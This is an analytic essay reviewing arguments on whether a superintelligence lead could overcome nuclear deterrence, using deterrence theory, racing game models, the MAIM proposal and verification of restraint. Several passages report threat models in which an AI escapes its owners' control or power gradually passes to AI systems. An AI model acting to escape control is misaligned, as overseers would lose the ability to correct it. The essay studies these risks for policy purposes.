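Even a tenfold fall in costs is uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how much of their spending AI could affect. Research and development makes up 28–48% of it, and administration and sales another 21–22%. The rest, 31–51%, is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, parts and technicians. If AI made both of the first two categories free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's. To reach a tenth of today's total, the direct costs would also have to fall by roughly 70–80%.

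Pimpale replies that the price of parts is mostly the price of skilled work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing. He doesn't count on progress in robotics, which could lower costs further. His argument is therefore plausible for satellites made in small numbers, but weaker for tens of thousands of interceptors, because design is a smaller share of the cost when a factory makes many copies, and launching them still costs money.

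The taboo might also weaken. Pimpale cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on the growing accuracy of missiles. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a much smaller explosion, and he thinks future strikes could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Even if he is right, the attacker would risk retaliation against its own cities if it failed to find every weapon.

The rival can respond by building more weapons, but if the leader's costs are far lower, each new silo may cost the rival more than the leader spends on the weapons to destroy it. Pimpale also considers a treaty, though he thinks the leader would have little reason to sign one. The last options he considers are sabotage or a preventive attack against the leader's AI programme before the gap becomes too wide.

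### Whether countermeasures arrive in time

Most of these writers agree that countermeasures exist but disagree about whether a rival could deploy them before the leader was ready to strike. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress gives the leader a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a historical reason to worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Intercontinental missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs each threatened deterrence, but they arrived slowly enough for both superpowers to adjust. The essay imagines that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to attack before the Soviet Union could diversify its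 nuclear forces. An AI that automated military research might create a similar gap by moving one country years or decades ahead of others.

On this view, a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time. A state with advanced AI can use that time to make its arsenal harder to destroy. A state without it eventually falls too far behind, even if the leading state never has a moment when an attack looks safe. The essay is more pessimistic than Winter-Levy, who stresses that many countermeasures don't require a country to be at the technological frontier. Netting, decoys and faster trucks are cheap for any country, but they work better against a search for launchers than against, for example, a drone that already follows each submarine.

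How much warning the rival gets depends on what the leader has to build. Nobody can hide thousands of new satellites or a network of sensors across the Pacific. The Trump administration estimated that its Golden Dome missile defence would take three years, which the essay's author calls generous, and a rival could use those years to add warheads or other means of delivery. But if an AI learned to locate launchers from data that American satellites already collect, China might see no sign of it, and Winter-Levy thinks this could open a more dangerous window. A leader with a seven-month lead might then have most of that time to use its new ability, although its armed forces would still have to check the results and plan and prepare an attack.

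Some of China's options are much faster than others. According to Pentagon figures reported by El Cronista, its stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, or roughly 100 warheads a year. At that rate it could add fewer than 60 in seven months, and the estimate for all of 2025 was only about 20. Kristensen and colleagues report that China's existing nuclear material might be enough for about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, so a much larger stockpile would require producing more material. But China could put several hundred of its stored warheads on missiles. It could also disperse its launchers, send its submarines to sea and adopt launch on warning faster than it could build new weapons.

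A state can also act before the threat appears. Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that since the 1960s the size and shape of China's nuclear force have followed its leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is. Those leaders already have reason to consider AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help to find and strike China's missiles. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review documents fears and does not show that AI can already locate the missiles.

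The responses to these fears make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but they carry their own dangers. Winter-Levy points out that faster launchers have more accidents, and that officers authorized to fire on their own might do so by mistake. Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Even if deterrence survives the arrival of superintelligence, it could become more likely to fail by accident.

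Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power also depends on the target. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expresses doubt that the United States could overcome China's deterrent, even after winning the race to AGI, because China could use its own AI to strengthen its forces. Russia has a far larger arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons might protect it for years while everything around them became obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so an attacker that learned to track submarines would not also need to find silos or mobile launchers.

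## Deterrence theory: what a nuclear-armed state that is behind can still resist

Suppose the countermeasures work, and every major nuclear power can still destroy an attacker's cities after a first strike. The state that reached superintelligence first then has better weapons than anyone else, and perhaps a much larger economy. But how much it can take from its rivals still depends on what they would risk a nuclear war to keep.

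### Punishment without victory

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. A state uses brute force to take or hold something regardless of what its enemy wants. It uses the power to hurt to coerce the enemy, by threatening pain that the enemy can avoid by complying. Two countries can each devastate the other even though only one of their armies can defeat the other, so a stronger army does not by itself keep a country safe.

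For most of history, an army had to win before it could do the greatest harm to the enemy's civilians. In the First World War, the Germans could not reach most French civilians until they had beaten the French army. In the Second World War, bombers could fly over the front, but with conventional explosives they could not terrorise Britain or Germany into surrender. With nuclear weapons, a country that is losing every battle can still devastate an enemy whose army is undefeated. Schelling thinks this matters more than the size of the explosions. He notes that by August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated the Japanese without nuclear weapons, given enough time.

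Schelling adds that a state keeps its power to hurt only if its enemy cannot destroy its weapons before they are fired. He gives the example of two gunfighters in a Western town, who can each kill the other, though usually only the slower one dies. The rest of this argument assumes that AI could not disarm a nuclear power in this way.

His account of coercion also suggests why complete domination would be especially hard to extort. Coercion works only if the victim is better off complying than resisting, and believes that the pain will stop if he complies. A government can expect to survive giving up a disputed reef, but if it gives up its weapons and its independence, it loses most of what it was trying to protect and has no way to make the victor keep its promises.

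### Wrestling matches and auctions

James Fearon builds on Schelling in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He compares a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the result. Between nuclear powers, a serious conflict is more like an auction in which the bids are risks. Each side can raise the danger of nuclear war, or even use a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to go further gets its way. A state that has lost on the conventional battlefield can still raise that danger. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says the "balance of nerves" decides such a contest more than the balance of power does.

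A simple calculation shows how the auction works. A state that stands firm risks nuclear war, while a state that gives in loses whatever is at stake. It should therefore stand firm as long as

risk of nuclear war < value of what is at stake ÷ cost of nuclear war.

Suppose nuclear war would do each side 100 units of damage. The rival government values its survival at 80, while the leader values overthrowing it at 10. They also dispute a reef, which matters slightly more to the leader. In the last column, the leader has acquired defences that would prevent three quarters of the damage to it.

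| Dispute | Value to leader | Value to rival | Most risk the rival will run | Most risk the leader will run | The same, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthrowing the rival's government | 10 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| A reef | 3 | 2 | 2% | 3% | 12% |

The rival will run far more risk than the leader when its own survival is at stake, while the leader will run slightly more than the rival over the reef. With defences, the leader can run much more risk over the reef and anything of similar importance, but still less than the rival would run to survive. To exceed that, its defences would have to prevent more than seven eighths of the damage. A leader that could only partly counter a nuclear arsenal could therefore win many lesser disputes long before it became completely dominant.

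Real governments don't know how much risk their rivals will accept, and each has reason to exaggerate how much it will accept itself. Two states may both keep raising the risk because each expects the other to back down. Fearon therefore thinks nuclear-armed states still face a danger of war, which grows with how much both sides care about the issue in dispute, as over Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir or Taiwan.

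### North Korea

Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. American pressure has not even persuaded North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons.

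Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at 1,000 to one, ten times the gap that Sytsma treats as extreme in simulations. He adds that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the questions Russia cares about most.

North Korea shows that a very poor state with nuclear weapons and other advantages can be safe from invasion, but it doesn't show that the nuclear weapons alone made it safe. Nobody invaded it in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China, and as Fearon notes, Seoul is close enough to the border to be dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. Russia is better evidence in one respect, because it has no great-power protector, though it is also much larger and harder to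 occupy.

Even if Fearon is right about North Korea, the comparison may not reassure an American who fears losing the race. North Korea has kept its government, but it is poor and isolated, and other countries make most of the decisions that affect its region. A country left in that position would have escaped domination but still lost a great deal.

### Contests below the nuclear threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that might bring sub-nuclear dominance: next-generation drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. But whether an attack stays below the nuclear threshold also depends on how the victim reacts. The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure. A cyberattack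 that left 300 million people without electricity or clean water would plausibly count as such an attack. The leading state could safely use such a weapon only for smaller attacks, which would give it less power over the victim.

Smaller attacks on nuclear powers do happen. Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, although Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response to such an attack. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the drone attack as part of a wider failure of deterrence. None of these attacks threatened to overthrow a government, so they are consistent with Fearon's argument. But they show that the threshold for nuclear retaliation can be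 much higher than governments claim, and that a leading state with excellent drones might badly damage a rival without crossing it.

An arsenal is also better at protecting what a state has than at getting it something new. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which means persuading someone not to act, from compellence, which means making someone change what they are already doing (Arms Control Association, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*). *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state, and found that nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than other states'. A country that is behind in AI therefore probably could not use its arsenal to make the leader share its technology or lift sanctions.

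Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that compellence works best when the threatening state can credibly seize what is in dispute and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. A large force of cheap autonomous drones might meet both, so a leader in AI could be unusually good at compelling other states, including nuclear-armed ones, in disputes too small to justify nuclear war.

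It is unclear how far the historical record supports this. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both sides of the debate about nuclear compellence have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies take too little account of strategic selection. Governments choose which threats to make and which to resist. For example, if a weaker state gives way before its opponent makes an open threat, the data omit the opponent's success. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection, but no correction can recover cases that were never recorded.

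Fearon agrees that AI could help a state win marginal territory from a nuclear power. He gives the example of China using AI-guided missiles to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour the defender overall, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit. Mutual hacking might also discourage attacks, since neither side could be sure its own systems would work. But a side that could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling the other's would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

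Nuclear risk could also return to these smaller disputes. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the United States, China and Russia are seeking to field "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars. A state losing a conventional war to an opponent with better AI might threaten to use one. This would make it harder for the leading state to benefit from its superiority, but would also make nuclear war more likely.

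The leading state could use economic pressure and alliances to coerce its rival without fighting. It could offer cheap AI services to every country that stopped trading with the rival, which could hardly threaten dozens of countries with nuclear war for changing suppliers. Winter-Levy says that sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear powers. A monopoly on superintelligence might make sanctions more painful than any before, but North Korea has refused to disarm despite losing most of its foreign trade.

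Subversion is harder to deter because the victim may not know who is responsible, or whether anyone is. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade a large majority of a country to believe whatever the AI's owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to spread distrust instead, which makes it harder for a government to get people to act together. That would do little to help the leading state control its rival, but it might help a lot if the leading state only wanted the rival to fall further behind.

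A leader could also sabotage its rival's AI programme. A government might not risk nuclear war over ruined training runs or damaged data centres. Sabotage could be enough for a DSA under Pimpale's definition, which requires only that an actor can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. If it worked for long enough, the leader could make its lead permanent without an invasion. But a rival that believed the DSA premise would regard its AI programme as essential to its survival, and might treat an attack on the programme as a threat to that survival.

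### Slow economic eclipse

Davidson's account of how one country could outgrow the rest leaves out the use of force. A nuclear-armed country that foresaw this outcome could in principle threaten war to prevent it, but the threat would be hard to believe. It would be an attempt at compellence, demanding that the leading country give up growth it values highly. The threatening country would also have to choose a day to carry out the threat, even though its situation would be little worse that day than the day before. And its government knows what nuclear war would be like, but could only guess what life would be like under a much richer rival.

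Nuclear weapons did not prevent the Soviet Union's decline. Between 1989 and 1991 it lost control of eastern Europe and then broke up, while it still had tens of thousands of warheads. Its leaders did not use them to stop this, and it is hard to say whom they could usefully have threatened. But Russia kept most of the arsenal, and no foreign power has been able to dictate its most important decisions since.

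The leader might also make many small demands instead of one large one. Suppose it makes 20 demands, each for something worth 4 units to the rival on the scale of the earlier table. Together they are worth 80, as much as the survival of the rival's government, but for any single one the rival should accept at most a 4% risk of nuclear war. If the rival considers each demand separately, it may concede all 20. To prevent this, the rival has to treat an early demand as the beginning of a series and convince the leader that it will fight over something that looks trivial.

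A state that is slowly being overtaken can make a more believable threat if it ties the threat to a specific act. A rival could not credibly threaten war over another 20% growth in American output, but it might if the United States began to deploy defences that would make the rival's missiles useless. The same might be true of an attempt to claim most of the solar system's resources. The most dangerous case is one in which growth will eventually fund a way to defeat the rival's deterrent, because the rival would then have a reason to act before it lost the power to resist.

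### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib (2025), scholars of law and philosophy, argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race. They reason that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives AGI, and that the danger is grave whoever wins if it does not.

They acknowledge that the winner gains a lot even if deterrence survives. The United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Ukraine, and probably not over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think that if the United States lost the race, it would lose the power "to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory. The winner could usually prevail in proxy wars, so they think it might start many more of them without greatly increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war.

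That may overestimate how often the better-armed side wins. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted the United States despite its far superior technology. The distinction between proxy wars and nuclear danger may not hold either, since a state that kept losing such wars might eventually escalate. But the first half of the dilemma is a sound objection to the DSA premise as long as deterrence lasts. The objection would fail if deterrence survived the arrival of AGI but collapsed ten years later, after the leading state had grown much stronger.

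In the second half, part of the danger comes from how threatened states would respond. Goldstein and Salib suggest that these states might let more people order a launch, in case drones killed the president. They might build their own versions of the Soviet Dead Hand, perhaps set to launch unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. A weaker state might even hide a stockpile somewhere remote and threaten to detonate it there, in the hope that the resulting nuclear winter would ruin everyone. No missile defence could stop that. All these measures increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

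A government might adopt them anyway because they could work. War on the Rocks describes research in which respondents found Russian nuclear threats more credible, and were more willing to back down, when the threats were automated. Answering a survey is very different from governing in a crisis, but the result fits the logic of the auction, because a state that has handed the decision to a machine can't lose its nerve.

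"Whoever wins" is the weakest part of the argument. An accidental nuclear war would harm both countries, but if they got through the transition safely, the winner would be the only state with a usable nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib write that this state could demand tribute or annex other countries. An advocate of racing can accept all of this and see it as the best reason to come first. The second half of the argument therefore does not refute the DSA premise, because it describes a world in which the premise is true and adds that getting there would be extremely dangerous.

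Governments also won't know which half of the dilemma they are in. A state whose submarines are safe may still fear that its rival's AI has found them, and build a dead hand as a precaution. Countries may also be in different halves, since Britain's deterrent would be easier to break than Russia's.

### States without nuclear weapons

Fearon's argument applies directly only to the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. He says that AI would make armed forces more effective at taking territory from non-nuclear opponents. If the first state to reach superintelligence wanted to rule Brazil, Indonesia or Mexico, deterrence theory would give little reason to think it couldn't. People there could still resist an occupation, as Iraqi insurgents did after 2003, but probably less well against machine soldiers and police.

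Some of these countries have a nuclear-armed ally, but an ally's protection is less reliable than a country's own arsenal. The United States would run a much higher risk of nuclear war to save itself than to save Japan or South Korea. If China became far stronger in AI, the United States would also be less able to defend them with conventional forces alone. If the United States won the race, its allies would have no nuclear protection against it, except to the extent that British and French weapons covered Europe.

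Dominating these countries could also help the leader against its nuclear rivals. Together they produce more than 40% of world output. If the United States, with about 25%, brought them all into a trading bloc under its control, the bloc would produce about two thirds, which is more than the half that Davidson thinks a bloc needs to outgrow everyone else. The leader could then try to use that wealth to overcome the remaining nuclear arsenals. But it would have to hold the bloc together for years, and the other members would have a strong reason to build nuclear weapons. Some, such as Japan and Germany, have the industry to do so, though the leader might attack before they finished.

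## Game theory: whether the claim, if true, favours racing

Even if the first state to reach superintelligence could overpower every other, including nuclear powers, it wouldn't follow that a state should race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument, and assume that governments understand it and care above all about their own survival. They conclude that a race would be so dangerous that each of two rival states would prefer both to hold back, and would race only if it expected the other to.

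### Why a decisive prize is also a dangerous one

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage only if two conditions hold. Military capability must rise suddenly, because during a gradual rise rivals could keep up or interfere in time. The new capability must also defeat existing deterrents, above all the rival's nuclear weapons. These conditions, they argue, also make war, loss of control and tyranny at home more likely.

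War becomes more likely because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might limit the attack to hacking, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope for a limited response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about how governments would act, since the players had nothing real to lose.

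They see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what is at stake, but then, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely because a project of this size needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or China might expect to win, which would require a race so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work. Their answer to the first possibility is too quick, because China might be unaware today and realise later, and an American government might want to finish before then.

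Better security against spies doesn't remove the danger, because China has a stronger reason to attack if it can't steal the technology. If it can steal it, the United States doesn't get far ahead.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but argue that if the DSA premise is true, losing control would be both more harmful and more likely. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. And if capability rises suddenly, developers have little time to find out whether methods that controlled one generation of AI also work on a far more capable one. The first argument follows almost directly from the premise, but the second depends on how hard control turns out to be, which nobody knows.

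The danger at home comes from the small group that would control the AI, such as a company or part of the security services. That group would have the same advantage over its own country that the country had over others, and could use it to stage a coup. A race makes a coup harder to prevent because it rewards speed and secrecy. This complicates the argument that the United States should race to protect democracy from China.

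Katzke and Futerman describe the three dangers as successive barriers a state must overcome to win. They give no probabilities, but a state with an 80% chance of getting past each one would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list more catastrophes, which they define as events about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. They add society breaking down under many rapid disruptions, and power passing gradually to AI systems that each do what their users want. Because these risks rest on different assumptions, rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Five independent risks of 5% each would give a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe.

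### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

The dangers of a race are a reason for restraint only if restraint helps avoid them. If a rival builds superintelligence anyway, a state that held back may still suffer the catastrophe it feared, or end up under the rival's control. Game theory is a way to compare these outcomes.

In the simplest model, two states each choose to race or to restrain themselves, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one state, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The other state has the same payoffs.

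| Situation | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | the same as the rival |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | race |
| Tolerable second place | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | restrain |

In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to restrain itself if the other does, and to race if the other does. Both outcomes are stable, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. If the rival restrains itself with probability q, restraint is the better choice when

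4q + 1(1 − q) ≥ 3q + 2(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least one half.

Raising the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by restraining. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing see the world this way. If instead the payoff of racing alone stays at 3 and the payoff of restraining alone rises from 1 to 3, each state does better by restraining whatever its rival does.

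The DSA premise mainly determines how bad it is for a state to restrain alone. If the winner can dominate everyone for good, the payoff for restraining alone is 1 or less. If second place is unpleasant but tolerable, that payoff could be 3. The premise therefore rules out the last row of the table, but doesn't determine which of the other two rows applies.

### What racing alone is worth

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if each state would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, and a trust dilemma if each would rather both held back. Suppose a state values safe dominance at 6, mutual restraint at 4, and a major war, a loss of control or a coup at 0. If it has a 51% chance of avoiding all three disasters, racing alone is worth about 3, less than mutual restraint, so the game is a trust dilemma. If it has a 94% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all three is 83%.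 Racing alone is then worth about 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The switch happens when the overall chance of success passes two thirds.

Someone who is optimistic about control can therefore accept the DSA premise and still conclude that racing is always better. Katzke and Futerman disagree, writing that a "non-negligible probability" of catastrophe is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That is true only if a state values safe dominance only slightly more than mutual restraint. If it values dominance at 4.2 instead of 6, a 5% risk of catastrophe makes restraint better. At 6, the risk has to exceed one third.

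Their assumption about motives therefore matters a great deal. They treat states as defensive realists, which want security and don't seek expansion for its own sake. Such a state gains little from ruling others once it knows that nobody will rule it. The assumption fits an American government that races only because it fears China, but not one that wants to make permanent the dominance America gained when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure which kind of government it faces.

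In this model, safety research that raised the chance of success from 51% to 83% would make a race much less deadly but also more tempting. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless recommend sharing such research with rivals, since no state wants another to lose control of superintelligence. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If a race is likely anyway, making it less deadly is probably worth the added temptation.

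### Teams that cut safety to win

Each competitor decides not only whether to race but how much safety to give up. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this second decision in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

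A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If there are two teams and each knows the other's skill, the leader can be only as careful as the runner-up allows. Suppose the leader's skill is higher by Δ and its safety level is s. The runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore not overtake as long as

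s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1.

| Leader's margin in skill | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The DSA premise pushes enmity towards 1, since being permanently dominated is close to the worst thing a government can imagine. As enmity rises, teams with the same skills take much greater risks. Belief in the premise can therefore make a race more dangerous even if the premise is false.

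In the same model, teams take more risks on average when they know one another's skill, because a team that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay in front. Better intelligence about a rival therefore does not always make a race safer. But in the model every team is certain to race, and inspections that show a rival is not racing would have a different effect.

The last row of the table supports the common argument that a larger lead gives the leader more time for safety. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", and that the risks are greatest in a tight race. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and would then treat safety as an important goal. They doubt that the Trump administration would give safety that importance.

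The model also assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is and spends its whole margin on safety. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American policymakers do not know how far ahead they are and would not spend the whole margin on safety. People in Washington told Qian that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead, but none could say how far would be enough. Qian thinks this is partly because they misread some evidence as a Chinese lead in AI. For example, China has about twice as much electricity as America, but it is of limited use without advanced chips. If the leader never feels far enough ahead to slow down, a longer lead will not make it more careful.

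### Why a state might attack first

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* asks why states fight when an agreement would leave both better off. One of its answers is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to convince a weakening rival that it won't use its strength later, so the rival may prefer to fight now. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this reasoning to superintelligence.

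Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it and would suffer 20 in damage, so war is worth 30 to each. One of them, the leader, will soon have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), after which the other expects to keep only 5. The leader could promise the follower 40 permanently, which would leave both better off than war. But once the leader has a DSA, nothing can force it to keep the promise. The follower therefore attacks, because it expects 30 from war and only 5 from waiting.

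Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when the leader will not or cannot commit in advance to refrain from domination. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. But the follower needs such a commitment before the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, and AGI may come too late to help.

If nuclear weapons raised each side's loss from war from 20 to 100, attacking would be worth −50, and the follower would do better to accept 5. It might still try sabotage. Suppose sabotage has a 60% chance of restoring the old balance, worth 50, and nuclear war would be worth −100. Sabotage is then better than doing nothing as long as the risk of nuclear war is below about 26%. A government that took the DSA premise seriously might therefore accept a risk that it would otherwise consider far too high.

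Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would readily act on such calculations. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. Taiwan is a particular danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

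### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying on it and secretly interfering with training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to seek sole control.

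A country about to face superintelligence has a motive for sabotage because, as thezvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, it doesn't know what will happen but knows that it may soon be too late to act. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an even chance of sabotage that cut the racer's payoff from 5 to 1 would lower the average payoff from racing alone to 3. The game would then be a trust dilemma. Restraint would also be less frightening, because a state that held back could still stop a racer.

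The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has collected reasons to doubt that rivals could detect such a project and strike at the right time. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a dangerous new model. A breakthrough in algorithms may need no new building. A rival would probably need spies or hackers inside the project, and the leader would be trying hard to keep them out.

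Timing is difficult for a related reason. MAIM requires a state to attack because of a forecast, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack it can see. If it acts years early, its evidence is weak and the leader has time to rebuild. If it waits until the danger is obvious, the leader may already have copied the model elsewhere or be using it to defend its networks. Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a programme, and the alternative is to bomb a nuclear power.

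Katzke and Futerman's argument about war has the same weakness. A more sudden leap in capability gives a rival less warning, so it is less likely to attack in time. They can reply that building the data centres would take much longer than the final leap. But construction warns a rival only if it can tell which data centres matter, and companies now build enormous ones for ordinary business.

MAIM may therefore frighten governments without deterring them. A state that doubts it can stop a rival's superintelligence project at the last moment has a reason to sabotage the rival's AI development earlier and on weaker evidence. This could start a conflict over a project that would never have produced a decisive strategic advantage.

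### Whether restraint can be verified

Advocates of racing can accept that both sides would prefer mutual restraint and still reject it, because neither side could be sure that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman reply that certainty isn't necessary. A state in a trust dilemma cheats only because it fears that the other is cheating, unlike a state in a prisoner's dilemma, which cheats even when it knows the other is complying. Inspections in a trust dilemma therefore need only reduce that fear enough for each state to comply.

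Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is holding back. Given the trust dilemma's payoffs, it races. It then gets inspections that would catch a secret project 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, its estimate of the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 69%. Restraint is now the better choice, even though the inspections would miss 30% of secret projects.

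This depends heavily on how bad it is to restrain alone. If the payoff for that is −8 instead of 1, a state needs to be 91% sure that its rival will also restrain, and inspections could miss only about one secret project in 15. This is a strong form of the racers' reply, because the DSA premise is what makes restraining alone so bad. But if a race would probably end in disaster too, and the payoff when both race is −7, the required confidence falls back to 50%. The required confidence therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose than for both to race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the payoffs are 10 if both restrain, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. These payoffs make losing only slightly worse than both racing, while advocates of racing usually think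 the difference is enormous.

Arms control is also rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal military secrets, an argument Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. This problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not part of everything else a country does. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general meets neither condition but a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would depend on it yet.

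That was easier to believe in 2024. Amodei and others report that AI companies are already using their commercial models to build better ones. If so, a superintelligence project may be just the next step in an ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore work for some years and then become impossible to verify.

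Advocates of racing also reply that China will race whatever the United States does. If that were certain, racing would be the better choice even in a trust dilemma, because it would be worth 2 to the United States and restraint only 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified in that case, but they find such certainty implausible. They also argue that a state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose there is a 40% chance that China holds back. If this chance doesn't depend on American policy, racing is worth 2.4 to the United States and restraint 2.2. But if American racing would reduce the chance to 10%, racing is worth only 2.1, so restraint is the better choice at 2.2.

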